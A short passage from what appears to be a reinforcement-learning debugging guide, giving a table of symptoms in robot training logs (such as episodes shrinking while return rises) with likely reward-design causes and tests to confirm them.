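Many problems show up in the training logs before any of these tests are run, if the logs record why each episode ended. The termination flag alone doesn't distinguish reaching a goal from crashing. Shorter episodes with a rising return can mean that the robot is reaching its goal sooner or that it is crashing sooner.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test |
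|---|---|---|
| Episodes shrink while the return rises, and more of them end in failure | Failing early avoids negative rewards | Add a constant that makes the step rewards positive and retrain briefly. Episodes should get longer. |
| Episodes run to full length without progress | Surviving earns more than attempting the task | Score the policy without the survival bonus and measure distance or goals reached. Then retrain with a smaller bonus and see whether it starts moving. |
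| Violations reappear once termination is off | The simulator was ending episodes before more violations could occur | Count first and later violations separately. Frequent first violations mean the policy never learned the limit. Rare ones that last a long time mean it cannot recover. |
| Scores are good only from the usual starting states | Training covered too few states | Test from wider starts, alongside a policy trained on them. |
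| The recovery rate is high but the task suffers | The policy skips difficult parts and rejoins later | Score the task between the disturbance and the recovery, and watch recordings. |
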